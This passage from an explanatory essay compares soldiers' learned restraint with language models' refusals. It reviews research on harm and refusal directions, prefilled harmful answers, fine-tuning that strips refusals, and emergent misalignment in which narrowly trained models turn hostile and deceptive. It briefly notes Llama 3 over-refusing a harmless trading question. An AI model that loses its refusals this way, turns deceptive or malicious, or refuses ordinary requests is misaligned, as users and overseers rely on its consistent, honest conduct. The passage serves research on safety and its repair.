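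The scores depended on where in the text Zhao and colleagues measured them. At the last word of the request, the scores mostly reflected whether the request was harmful. Llama 3, for example, wrongly refused to explain how to "strangle options", a trading strategy, but such requests generally scored as harmless. A few markers then open the assistant's turn, and at the last of these, the scores reflected whether the model was about to refuse.

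Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the two signals have different effects. They subtracted the average internal state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, both taken at the last word of the request, to get a direction that represents harmfulness. A similar subtraction at the last marker gave a direction for refusal. Adding either direction to the internal states for harmless requests made Llama 3 refuse most of them, up to 94 percent with the harmfulness direction and 100 percent with the refusal direction.

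To separate the effects of the harm and refusal directions, the researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, where the right answer is "No", adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". So the refusal direction can make a model decline a request without changing its assessment of the harm.

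Fine-tuning on 50 to 400 harmful examples made the models answer harmful requests that weren't in the training set. The harm score for these requests hardly changed, regardless of the number of examples. Classifiers that Tian and colleagues trained on their fine-tuned models gave similar evidence. In the later layers, the chance that a classifier ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one stayed above 97 percent for all three models.

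Harmful requests don't always produce a strong harm signal, though. Among the harmful requests that the unaltered models answered, Zhao and colleagues' harm score flagged 94 percent in Llama 2, but only 59 percent in Llama 3 and 55 percent in Qwen 2. Models may therefore answer some harmful requests because they fail to recognise the harm. Zhao and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof, and they don't know whether the separation holds in larger models.

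### Partway through a harmful answer

The harm signal also persists while a model is writing a harmful answer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) started models' replies with long stretches of harmful text to see whether the models would stop. After 500 tokens of such text, Google's Gemma 2 refused to continue at most 1.3 percent of the time on any of four test sets.

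Zhang and colleagues then inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of the answer. With the marker, Gemma 2 refused between 79 and 94 percent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had refused less than a quarter of the time after 100 harmful tokens, but with the marker it refused more than 95 percent of the time, even after 500. Refusal training mostly affects how a reply begins, and the marker makes the model treat the next word as the beginning of a reply.

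This is a good example of masking. The earlier harmful text prevents the refusal, which returns without new training once the marker gives the model a fresh start. But these models had never lost their ordinary refusals, so the experiment shows that context can mask a refusal but doesn't settle whether fine-tuning does too.

In a second version of the method, which doesn't depend on the model refusing, Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) to read the model's internal state at the inserted marker and stop the text if it looked harmful. The probe stopped at least 99.7 percent of Gemma 2's harmful answers on each test set. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, it caught more than 99 percent of harmful answers that were 100 tokens long. After fine-tuning on harmful answers, it caught about 90 percent in Gemma 2 and nearly all in Llama 2.

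Zhang and colleagues report these figures as refusal rates and take them as evidence of an innate sense of harmfulness. But the model hasn't refused anything here, because the probe makes the decision. The probe may also just have been detecting what the text was about, since the harm is obvious once a model has written hundreds of words of a harmful answer. A separate classifier from IBM, which had no access to Gemma 2's internal states, caught between 95.6 and 99.6 percent of the same answers by reading them.

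The version that relies on the model's own refusals is better evidence that a disposition survives. Under fine-tuning, it was more stable than a rival method that trains models to refuse partway through an answer. It was less stable than the probe, so the information about harm lasted better than the tendency to act on it.

### What it takes to restore refusal

If a fine-tuned model needs *n* examples to relearn to refuse, and a control model that never had refusal training needs *c*, the saving is 1 − *n*/*c*. A saving near zero would suggest that the earlier refusal training left nothing that helps the model relearn.

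The choice of control can change the answer completely. To take made-up numbers, if a fine-tuned model needed 50 examples to relearn refusal and a base model needed 1,000 to learn it, the saving would be 95 percent. But a base model also has to learn how to act as an assistant. If an assistant trained without any refusals needed only 60 examples, the saving would be 17 percent. The best control would therefore have the same assistant training, minus the refusals. Even with that control, the fine-tuned model could relearn slowly although part of its old restraint survived, because fine-tuning on harmful examples may have taught it to comply, and it would have to unlearn that first.

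Two recent methods restore refusals without retraining. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 2 that other developers had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. Its method, SPECTRA, finds a refusal direction in the original model and adds a small change to the fine-tuned model's weights. The more the model's internal state resembles those that harmful requests produce, the harder this change pushes it towards refusal.

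The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each fine-tuned model answered.

| Fine-tuned model | General requests | Requests in its own field | Own field, after SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 0 | 28.8 | 11.6 |
| Llama 2, law | 0 | 17.0 | 6.5 |
| Llama 2, finance | 0 | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 1 | 20.0 | 5.4 |
| Gemma 2, finance | 21 | 71.8 | 7.0 |

SPECTRA raised the rate of mistaken refusals of harmless requests by at most 1.3 percentage points. But four of the five models still refused nearly all the general requests before the repair, so in most of these cases the repair strengthened a weakened restraint.

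In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested a similar patch on a wider range of publicly available models. They extracted a direction from the original assistant once and applied it to every model in the same family. In a family based on a small Llama 3.2 model, the original scored 55.8 out of 100 for safety and the eight related models averaged 50.9. The patch raised their average to 59.3.

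### Restored or transplanted?

Both methods take the refusal direction from the original model, so the safety they restore is weak evidence that any restraint persisted after fine-tuning. Chhabra and colleagues also tried using the fine-tuned model's own refusal direction, which did little to repair the medical version of Llama 2. An automated jailbreak succeeded against that model 31 percent of the time before any repair, 25 percent with its own direction, and 4 percent with the original model's.

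Han and Takahashi's patch raised the Llama family's average safety score by 8.5 points, although these models had averaged only 4.9 points below the original assistant. If the patch had only uncovered a masked disposition, we would expect the score to return to about the original level. The patch also made the original assistant safer, though that model had lost no restraint, so it seems to add restraint whether or not any is missing.

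One of the eight Llama models is the pretrained model, which never had refusal training. A similar gain in that model would be strong evidence that the patch supplies the restraint itself, but an average over all eight can't show whether it gained. The safety scores are also noisy. Three AI judges decided whether each answer was a refusal, and all three agreed on only 22.4 percent of items across the whole study. With a single judge, the measured gain in safety could even become a loss.

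The fine-tuned models did at least respond to the borrowed direction. In the medical Llama, Chhabra and colleagues traced most of the weakened refusal signal to layers before the one they patched. The later layers could evidently still turn a stronger signal into a refusal. This ability may have survived from the original refusal training, or it may come from pretraining, since base models that start with an apology usually go on to refuse.

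How much of the original refusal direction survives fine-tuning also varies from model to model. Han and Takahashi measured the cosine between each fine-tuned model's refusal direction and the original's. In the small Llama family, it ranged from 0.18, meaning the two directions were nearly unrelated, to 1.00. A high cosine didn't guarantee that a model had kept its safety or its other abilities, so an intact direction isn't enough to show that the disposition survived.

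### Refusal outside the subject of the fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on harmful examples can remove refusals well beyond the subject of those examples. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen coding model on 300 general harmful requests paired with compliant answers, then tested it on requests for malicious code. It complied with 92 to 98 percent of the requests on three tests. Training on either of two sets of harmful coding examples reduced refusals less.

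Zhao and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They calculated separate harm and refusal directions for different kinds of risk. The harm direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the harm directions for other risks, while the average for the refusal directions was 0.89. If a model uses nearly the same refusal signal for every subject, damage to that signal should affect refusals on all of them.

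Harmless fine-tuning may instead make the restraint depend partly on context. All five of Chhabra and colleagues' models gave harmful answers more often in their own field than elsewhere. The medical Llama answered none of the general harmful requests but more than a quarter of the medical ones. It may have lost its restraint mainly where it had learned to be helpful, like the veteran who can fire in battle but hurts nobody at home. But the medical requests may have been harder to recognise as harmful, in which case the original Llama might have answered some of them too. Testing the original Llama on the same requests would show how much of the difference is due to the fine-tuning.

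### The pull of pretraining

If a soldier's restraint returns after a war, it is because the older lesson outlasts the newer one. A model's oldest lessons come from pretraining, before it learns to refuse. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that a fine-tuned model tends to drift back towards its pretraining behaviour, which lacks the restraint.

Ji and colleagues treat training as data compression. A model that gives the next word a probability of *p* can store that word in about −log₂ *p* bits, so better predictions mean shorter files. In their theory, one model compresses a huge set of pretraining text, a much smaller set of alignment examples (which include refusals), and a tiny set of new fine-tuning examples. Adding the new examples makes the model slightly worse at compressing both older sets. They prove, under certain assumptions, that compression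 worsens more for the smaller of the two, roughly in inverse proportion to size.

They compare this to two springs joined end to end. A pull stretches the soft spring further than the stiff one, and the stiffness times the stretch is the same for both. In their formula for a model, the size of a dataset plays the part of stiffness:

*F* ∝ |*D*ᵢ| · Δ*D*_KL(*P*_θ ‖ *P*_*D*ᵢ)

Here |*D*ᵢ| is the size of dataset *i*, and Δ*D*_KL is the change in the KL divergence between the model's predictions and that dataset. If the pretraining set is 10,000 times as large as the alignment set, a disturbance that raises the divergence from the pretraining text by 0.0001 should raise the divergence from the alignment examples by about 1. The result is an order-of-magnitude estimate, so the real ratio could differ by a constant factor.

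The proof assumes the model trains on all three datasets together, but developers train in stages, and the order matters a great deal. If dataset size alone decided the outcome, a few thousand refusals would hardly have changed a model already trained on trillions of words. The proof also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the theory over the whole course of pretraining and alignment.

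### Is it really a return?

Ji and colleagues' first experiment compared moving a model forwards and backwards along the same course of training. They fine-tuned a base model on a dataset in three parts and saved a copy after each part. They then trained an earlier copy on a later copy's answers, and the later copy on the earlier copy's answers. Going backwards produced a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets.

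The differences were often tiny on the safety data. For Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, moving back from the third copy to the second gave a loss of 0.2320, and moving forwards gave 0.2327. The gap was larger for Llama 3, at 0.2008 and 0.2427. The two directions also use different texts, so if earlier copies write more predictable answers, training on those answers will produce a lower loss even if the model has no tendency to revert.

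Ji and colleagues also tested for a rebound by training models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, and then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but they deteriorated faster and ended up less safe than the others. After the initial fall, the decline slowed. The same happened when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. The initial fall was faster in larger models and in those with more pretraining data.

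*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) explains the rebound using the spring analogy. A more thoroughly aligned model is further from its pretrained state, so the force pulling it back is stronger. If this is right, extra refusal training would make refusals easier to lose.

Guo and colleagues' results don't fit this well, because their Llama model with 10,000 extra refusal examples held up better under later fine-tuning than the one with only 256. They fine-tuned on harmless examples, whereas Ji and colleagues used unsafe ones, so the experiments don't directly contradict each other. But harmless examples are arguably a better test of whether a model drifts towards pretraining, since unsafe answers themselves push a model towards unsafe behaviour.

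After Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 assistant on harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers was about 19 percentage points above the base model's. If it had only returned to the base model's behavior, like a spring to its resting length, the two rates would have been about the same, so it must have learned something from the examples besides losing its refusals. Gemma's rate ended up slightly below its base model's, which is closer to what we would expect from a spring.

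Ji and colleagues show that later training can undo alignment quickly, and harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusals, as their theory predicts. These findings make the comparison with soldiers doubtful. A soldier's restraint is older than his military training, so if older lessons tend to last, his restraint should tend to survive that training. In a model, the same tendency would favour the state it was in before it learned to refuse.

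### Knowledge of harm and aversion to it

A person can know that an act is harmful and have any attitude towards it, including enthusiasm. A poisoner buys arsenic because he knows it is harmful, and a soldier who kills easily still knows that bullets kill people.

A language model probably acquires much of its knowledge of harm in pretraining, because representing which acts are harmful helps it predict the next word in a murder trial transcript or a safety leaflet. If the harm signal formed before refusal training, its survival is weak evidence that the effects of refusal training also survived.

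A model has at least a simple form of aversion to harm if strengthening its harm signal, with everything else held fixed, makes it more likely to refuse. Otherwise, it has only the knowledge that a request is harmful. By this standard, Llama 3 had an aversion before fine-tuning, because adding the harm direction made it refuse harmless requests. The effect was much weaker in Llama 2 and Qwen 2, so even a model that refuses reliably may not rely heavily on this signal.

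Other models can also represent harm without refusing. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of DeepSeek's R1 that often failed to refuse when they inserted the assistant's marker into a harmful answer. Their probe still detected nearly all of its harmful answers. They take this as a sign of hidden safety, but a model that was indifferent to harm could also represent it clearly and seldom act on that representation.

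The fine-tuned model in Tian and colleagues' study often began a refusal and then produced harmful content, which comes closer to a conflict. A masked disposition might cause this, as it might cause a soldier to hesitate before he fires. But the refusing words could also be a leftover habit of phrasing that has no influence on the rest of the answer.

The surviving harm signal is therefore better evidence of knowledge than of a masked disposition. Researchers could test whether the connection between that knowledge and refusal is blocked or gone by repeating Zhao and colleagues' experiment on a fine-tuned model, strengthening its harm signal step by step. If the model started refusing again, fine-tuning would only have weakened or outweighed the connection. If it kept complying while its answers to direct questions about harm changed, it would have the knowledge without the aversion.

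A company can use this knowledge even if the model doesn't act on it. Zhao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues propose monitoring the harm signal and blocking a request or an answer when the signal gets too strong. The restraint is then part of the monitoring system, which, like the protections companies can apply during fine-tuning, doesn't constrain anyone who has downloaded the weights.

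## Whether the change stays confined to its target

Tian and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on general harmful requests can also make it write malicious code. In that case a single restraint, the refusal to help with harm, weakened beyond what the training covered. Other restraints might weaken too. A man who has learned to shoot enemy soldiers might become quicker to hit people at home, and a model that has learned one kind of misconduct might start lying or giving cruel advice without being asked.

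### Violent offending by veterans

*Violent offending by UK military personnel deployed to Iraq and Afghanistan* (MacManus, Dean and colleagues, 2013) linked a random sample of 13,856 serving and former British personnel to national criminal records. Eleven percent of the men had ever committed a violent offence. A King's College London press release about the study, *UK military personnel at increased risk of violent offending*, put the share in the general population at 8.7 percent. Among men under 30, the shares were 20.6 percent in the military sample and 6.7 percent in the general population.

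These figures can't show how service changes a man, because a lifetime record includes what he did before he enlisted. Violence before service was among the strongest risk factors, along with youth and low rank. An army that recruits many young men who have already been in fights will have a high figure even if it changes none of them.

MacManus and colleagues better isolated the effect of service by comparing servicemen with one another. The hazard ratio in the table is the rate at which men in the first group offended divided by the rate in the second, adjusted for other differences between the groups.

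| Comparison | Violent offenders, first group | Second group | Adjusted hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat role or non-combat role | 6.3% | 2.4% | 1.53 |
| Five or more traumatic events, or at most one | 5.1% | 1.6% | 1.65 |
| Alcohol misuse after deployment, or none | 9.0% | 2.3% | 2.16 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder, or none | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.20 |

Deployment had no independent link with violent offending, but a combat role did. Before adjustment for other differences between the men, those in combat roles were about 2.6 times as likely to offend as the others. After adjustment they were about 1.5 times as likely, so those differences accounted for roughly two thirds of the extra offending. Some of the link seems to be real. *The mental health of the UK Armed Forces* describes an earlier study by MacManus's team, which adjusted for antisocial behaviour before enlistment and still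 found twice the odds of violence after deployment among men with a combat role.

Even if combat does make veterans more violent, it need not do so by weakening their reluctance to harm. MacManus and colleagues found that violence was linked more strongly to hyperarousal, the state of being constantly on guard, than to other symptoms of post-traumatic stress. A veteran who drinks heavily and startles easily may hit someone even though he is as reluctant to hurt people as he was before the war.

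About 94 percent of the men in combat roles had no such offence, as we would expect if their reluctance were gated, meaning off in battle and intact at home. But most people have no reason to attack anyone on an ordinary day, so a clean record may only mean that nothing tested the man's restraint. *Risk and protective factors for offending among UK Armed Forces personnel*, a later study of the same sample, found that all types of offending increased after people left the forces. If service had only suspended a restraint that returns in civilian life, we might have expected offending to fall. Military discipline may have been restraining some of these men, or they may have had more trouble with money and drink after they left.

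### Conscripts chosen by lottery

A draft lottery calls men up by chance, which removes the problem of what kind of man chooses to join. Australia chose its conscripts by drawing birth dates between 1965 and 1972. *Does the Military Train Men to Be Violent Criminals?* (Siminski, Ville and Paull, 2013) used court records from the three largest states to compare men whose birth dates were drawn with men whose dates weren't.

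Some of the men whose dates came up failed the medical, and some of the others volunteered, so the economists had to scale the difference in crime by the difference in service:

effect of service = (crime rate if drawn − crime rate if not drawn) / (share serving if drawn − share serving if not drawn)

For example, suppose men whose dates were drawn had 6.5 convictions for violent crimes per hundred men, the rest had 6.4, and being drawn raised the share who served by 15 percentage points. Service would then account for about 0.7 extra convictions (0.1/0.15) per hundred men who served because of the draw.

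The men born between January 1951 and June 1952 are the most useful, because the army trained conscripts from this group but sent none to Vietnam. Siminski and colleagues estimated that service lowered violent crime among these men by 36 percent, and they ruled out an increase of more than 3.6 percent with 95 percent confidence. Judging by their standard error, the interval extends down to a reduction of about 75 percent, so the estimate is imprecise, and the upper bound is low only because the estimate happened to be low. Across all 15 groups of conscripts, some of whom went to Vietnam, the estimated effect was almost exactly zero and the upper bound was 15 percent. The published version, *Does the military turn men into criminals?* (2016), ruled out effects on crime larger than about a tenth of the average rate in either direction.

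The court records begin in 1994, when these men were already in their forties, so a burst of violence soon after service would not appear in them. In *Drawn into Violence* (2012), Lindo and Stoecker studied American prisoners in 1979, seven to nine years after the Vietnam draft lotteries had called them up. Among white men, service raised the probability of being in prison for a violent crime by 0.34 percentage points, or about one man in 300, and lowered the probability for a non-violent crime by 0.30 points. They suggest that service may make the crimes men commit more violent without making men more inclined to commit crimes. However, the estimate for non-violent crime is weakly significant, and they found no consistent effect of the draft on prison admissions between 1983 and 1991.

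The American figure also combines the effects of training and combat, whereas the Australian conscripts born in 1951 and 1952 had only the training. Together with the British finding about combat roles, this makes combat a more likely cause of later violence than training. Grossman could object that Australian training was too mild to test his theory. Australia had introduced Trainfire in 1958 but decided in 1969 not to adopt Quick Kill, an American drill in rapid, instinctive shooting.

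### Support troops

Engen reports a claim by Ben Shalit, an Israeli military psychologist, that support troops in the Israeli forces broke the military code many times as often as combat troops did. Engen adds that similar evidence exists for American troops in Vietnam and German troops in the Soviet Union. These reports suggest that practice at killing does not loosen restraint in general, because if it did, combat troops should also behave worst towards prisoners and civilians.

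This counts against the idea that killing makes men generally lawless, but it is weak evidence about the reluctance to kill. A military code covers many offences besides violence. Support troops may also have more contact with civilians, more free time and less supervision, and armies may send their steadier recruits to combat units. Among British servicemen, however, men in combat roles committed more violent crimes than men in other roles. A combat unit might keep its men disciplined while they serve, but their experiences might still cause trouble later.

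On the whole, the evidence from soldiers fits a willingness to harm that is mostly confined to combat, with some carryover into other settings. Most men who have trained to kill, or have been in combat, do not go on to commit violent crimes. The increase in violence after combat is small in absolute terms and is associated with drinking and stress, so a general loss of restraint isn't needed to explain it.

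### From insecure code to malicious advice

Language models can change much more broadly after narrow training. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026) describes the original case, in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code, meaning programs with flaws an attacker could exploit. The models then expressed hostility to humans, gave malicious advice about everyday life, and acted deceptively in areas unrelated to programming.

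An emergently misaligned model can give a harmful answer to an innocent question, whereas a model that has just lost its refusals gives harmful answers only when someone asks for them. The equivalent in a soldier would be weapons training that also made him dishonest in everyday life.

One explanation is that the model has changed character. A base model learns to predict text by many kinds of writers, including malicious ones. Someone who secretly puts flaws in a customer's program is probably untrustworthy in other ways, so training on such programs may make the model more likely to write like that sort of person on any subject. In 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that internal "persona" features of this kind caused emergent misalignment, and that a few good examples could reverse it. Gulati and Raval cite other work that traced the behaviour to directions in a model's internal state that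 recur in harmful answers on any subject.

The effect is broad but uneven. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment varied from one test question to another, and that they could predict some of this variation from the model's internal states on the same questions before the narrow fine-tuning. In this, models resemble the British servicemen, whose conduct before enlisting was one of the best predictors of their later conduct.

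Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues repeated one narrow fine-tuning with different learning schedules, looking for a run in which the model learned the task equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong example. They also compared the model's internal states before and after fine-tuning, and the changes on the training prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with those on unrelated test questions. The training seems to have shifted these states in much the same direction whatever the prompt was about, which would explain why the behaviour spread.

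Fine-tuning on a narrow subject need not change a model's behavior outside that subject. EdgeRunner's fine-tuning on military material left its model's refusals intact, even though much of the material was about violence. But the study measured only refusals, and the material wasn't a set of bad answers, so the model could learn about war without learning to give bad advice.

### A model that looks at pictures

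Gulati and Raval tested whether the effect also occurs in a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. They fine-tuned Gemma 3, a small Google model with four billion weights, on 1,500 examples that paired a photograph of a face with a racist answer to a question about the person. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added numbers, and varied its rank, which sets how many numbers it adds.

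The researchers then asked the model 250 general questions about photographs and 150 text-only questions. Another model scored each answer for misalignment from 0 to 100. The unaltered model scored about 1 on the questions with photographs.

| LoRA rank | Questions with photographs | Questions in text alone |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 39.1 | 1.2 |
| 128 | 70.7 | 41.2 |

At the lower rank, the change seems to depend on the type of input. The model misbehaved when given an image but hardly at all on text alone, so someone who tested it only in text would have thought it safe. At the higher rank, the model also misbehaved on text alone.

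The photographs were somewhat related to the training. Gulati and Raval took them from a collection of everyday scenes, and they describe the bad answers as increasingly stereotypical as well as harmful. A model trained to insult people in pictures may have just kept doing so, so the text score of 41 is better evidence that the change spread than the higher score on photographs. The two sets also contained different questions, so the gap between their scores can't be due only to the presence of an image.

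Gulati and Raval also had the model answer each question three times and kept only the worst score. A model that gives a bad answer 30 percent of the time has about a 66 percent chance (1 − 0.7³) of giving at least one bad answer in three tries. They report that average scores followed the same trends, so using the worst score affects the size of the numbers more than the pattern.

Gulati and Raval also mixed the racist examples with harmless ones. They report that a mixture with only 10 percent harmful data still produced a score of 39.12, with a margin of 1.51. But they give the same score and margin for the rank 8 model trained on harmful data alone. A copying mistake is more likely than two different experiments agreeing to the second decimal place, so the 10 percent result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

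### Attempts to undo it

Gulati and Raval tried two ways of repairing the rank 128 model. They fine-tuned it again on about 2,000 safe examples from a different subject, which lowered its score on photographs from 70.7 to 40.8. They also tried steering, in which a program changes the model's internal state while it is answering and leaves the weights alone. If **c** is the average difference between the misaligned model's internal state and the original's, the program replaces each state **h** by

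**h** − α**c**

where α sets the strength. The best setting brought the score down to 50.4. At one layer, raising α from 1.1 to 1.7 made the score rise again from 55 to 69, probably because the model's answers had become less coherent.

Neither repair came close to the original score of about 1, whereas OpenAI's researchers had reversed emergent misalignment with few examples. The experiments used different models, types of data and scoring methods, so the results don't contradict each other. Gulati and Raval also repaired their model with examples from an unrelated subject, because a company may not know what the harmful data was about. Those examples still removed over 40 percent of the misalignment, so good behaviour can evidently spread from a narrow set of examples too.

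Gulati and Raval hoped a repair could be precise, because ten directions accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the variation in the misaligned model's internal states. But they measured variation in the states themselves, not in how those states differed from the original model's. An unaltered model's states may also vary mostly along a few directions, so the figure doesn't establish that the misalignment is confined to those ten.

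### Training a model to misbehave on request

Inoculation prompting tries to prevent the spread. During fine-tuning, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour or describes the assistant as one that would produce it. The developer removes the instruction before anyone uses the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned models on insecure code with the added line "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When tested without that line, or with one telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the finished models showed no emergent misalignment. The training code was as insecure as before, so the added line prevented the misalignment.

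This is probably because training changes a model most when the model gives the training text a low probability. If the line about being evil has already made insecure code likely, training has less to change.

Another 2025 paper, *Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment*, tests this idea with harmless traits. In one experiment, the training favoured answers that were both playful and brief, but the goal was for the model to learn only the playfulness. When the training instructions asked for brief answers, the finished model was almost as playful as after ordinary training but hardly any briefer than before training.

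The researchers propose that training changes a trait by the gap between the level it favours and the level the instruction already produces, and that a fraction *k* of this change carries over to conversations without the instruction. Suppose, for illustration, that training favours a brevity of 6 out of 10. If the instruction already produces 6, training changes nothing. If the instruction produces 8, training lowers brevity by 2, and with *k* at 0.5 the model becomes one point less brief in ordinary conversation than it was before training. The experiment included a case in which the instruction overshot the favoured level like this. The explanation assumes that *k* is roughly constant, which the researchers call their strongest assumption.

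Inoculation hides the bad behaviour more than it prevents the model from learning it. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues found that they could bring the misalignment back relatively easily by telling the inoculated models "You are evil". Some of that may be obedience, since a model might play a villain when told to. But "You write insecure code" also brought back some misalignment, and so did "You write secure code", an instruction that a developer could easily give a coding assistant with good intentions.

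### Lawful killing and murder

Armies also teach recruits that they may shoot an enemy soldier in battle but that shooting a prisoner or a neighbour is murder. Siminski and colleagues suggest that the effects of training are most likely to fade if recruits separate their role as soldiers from their place in civilian society. Inoculation prompting is similar in that the model, like the recruit, learns a harmful act together with an explanation of why it is happening, and the explanation limits where else the act occurs. This comparison is the author's own and doesn't come from the research on either subject.

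Neither kind of limit always works. Some soldiers suffer moral injury over lawful killings, and an inoculated model can misbehave after an innocent instruction about code.

The main objection to the comparison is that a justification changes what a soldier believes, while an inoculation prompt may change only which cue triggers the behaviour. A soldier who accepts that he may kill only combatants can apply that rule to new cases. If he learns that the men in a building are medical staff, he has a reason not to fire, even though his uniform, his rifle and the order to attack have not changed.

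The evidence on inoculation mostly supports this objection. Calling the assistant malicious and evil doesn't justify insecure code. An army that did the same would tell its recruits that they were murderers, and nobody would expect this to keep them peaceful at home. The explanation in terms of *k* doesn't involve permission either, since it depends only on how much of the behaviour the instruction already produces. A model that had learned "insecure code is acceptable when someone asks for it" would have no reason to misbehave after an instruction to write secure code. The two instructions have nearly the same words but opposite meanings, so the model seems to have been responding partly to the words.

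But the objection assumes that soldiers act on their beliefs in combat. Jason Moore, the Ranger who fired at "just targets" in Mogadishu, did not work out what he thought about it until years later. The Australian army's doubts about Quick Kill concerned the same problem. According to a 1970 training report quoted by Siminski and colleagues, the technique was often hard to use in the province where the Australians fought, because soldiers there had to identify a target before firing. A soldier who shoots before he can tell a guerrilla from a farmer is reacting to movement rather than acting on his beliefs about lawful killing.

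Researchers could test models for the same difference by varying the reason and the wording separately. They would first fine-tune a model to do something harmful only when the request includes a good reason, such as a security team's need for flawed code to practise on. One test would then give the same reason in completely different words. Another would keep the original words but add a fact that defeats the reason, such as that the code is going into a hospital's live system. A model that had learned something like a soldier's rule would write the flawed code in the first test and decline in the second.

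## Whether a restraint instilled earlier is harder to remove

Refusal training comes late in a model's training, and fine-tuning on a hundred examples can undo much of it. Some people conclude that a model should learn its values early, as a child does. That would help only if early lessons are harder to override than late ones. Military training casts doubt on this, because it can override a reluctance to harm that most soldiers learned as children.

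### Raising a model like a child

Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, want values to be part of a model's training from the start. They think values usually come last by historical accident. Early models could do so little that developers worried only about making them more capable. When the models became powerful, developers kept the existing procedure and added values at the end.

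Aydin and colleagues would instead rewrite the pretraining text as the experience of a single narrator rather than the work of many authors. The narrator would mention that he is reading *Moby Dick* today, and the text of the book would follow. He might learn about forestry from a kind grandfather who also talks about caring for the land. He would learn simple ideas about honesty before encountering hard cases in medicine or law. There is too much text to rewrite by hand, so an existing AI assistant would do it.

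Aydin and colleagues expect this to make a model's knowledge, skills and values hard to separate. If they are right, trying to remove the values would damage the skills too. But the values would be protected by their connection to the skills rather than by when they were learned, and a developer might be able to create that connection late in training. Aydin and colleagues argue for the proposal but report no experiments. They also warn against relying too heavily on comparisons with upbringing, although people are the only generally intelligent creatures that anyone has taught values.

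### The restraint that came with mother's milk

Marshall described American soldiers as having absorbed the ban on killing in infancy, an upbringing much like the one this proposal imitates. Yet in both his account and Grossman's, this restraint, by then about twenty years old, gave way within weeks or months.

Marshall probably guessed his early figure, so the soldiers' story is poor evidence that early restraints are weak. But it is a problem for anyone who uses it to show that even deep dispositions can be overridden, and then recommends early training to make a model's refusals hold. If the story is true, the soldiers' restraint gave way even though it formed early.

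The comparison with children also mixes the effect of early teaching with other effects. A child's moral education starts early, but it also lasts for years, and other people and the law keep enforcing it after the child grows up. Any of these could explain why most adults never kill anyone. Studying people won't settle which one does, because hardly anyone first learns the prohibition as an adult.

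Instilling a restraint early might also make it more likely to return after it is removed, without making it harder to remove. A soldier's restraint might then return only once the soldier was home. A similar pattern in a language model would do little to reassure a company that publishes the model's weights, since the harm happens while the restraint is off.

### Safety lessons during pretraining

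Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tried something close to model raising on a small model with 1.7 billion weights. They scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and had another model rewrite the moderately harmful ones to explain the harm. For instance, a page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a child asks a parent about the picture. The worst pages became dialogues in which someone politely refuses a harmful request, and then short essays on why such requests are wrong.

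All versions of the model then went through nearly the same assistant training, which included learning to refuse requests, and they seldom gave harmful answers afterwards. Clear differences between the versions appeared only when Maini and colleagues fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered after fine-tuning on mathematics |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web pages | 38.8% |
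| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten harmful ones | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral essays | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning tags | about 8% |

Removing harmful pages made the model less safe, perhaps because it had never learned to recognise what it should refuse. Rewriting the pages and adding refusals and essays roughly halved the rate of harmful answers.

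For the last row, the researchers scattered a special warning tag through harmful pages during pretraining, so the model learned to predict the tag in harmful text. When the model writes an answer, a search program tracks several continuations and repeatedly discards the half in which the tag is most likely to come next. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave this program out, so the 20.0 percent is a better measure of the model's own restraint.

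These results don't isolate the effect of starting early. The rewritten pages alone came to about 100 billion tokens, far more than a model sees in ordinary refusal training. The model may have kept more of its restraint because it had more safety training, or better training. Fine-tuning on mathematics is also a mild test, since none of the examples rewards a harmful answer.

### Varying the starting point

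Some of the same researchers then varied when the lessons began. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models on 600 billion tokens each and introduced the safety lessons at the start, after 20 percent of the training, after 60 percent, or never. Until the lessons began, each model was trained only on safe pages.

After fine-tuning on mathematics, the model whose safety lessons began 20 percent of the way through training was the safest when it wrote answers in the ordinary way. Starting the lessons at the very beginning worked best only with the search program. The model that started at 20 percent had fewer safety lessons, with 480 billion tokens of training left when they began instead of 600 billion, so quantity can't explain its advantage.

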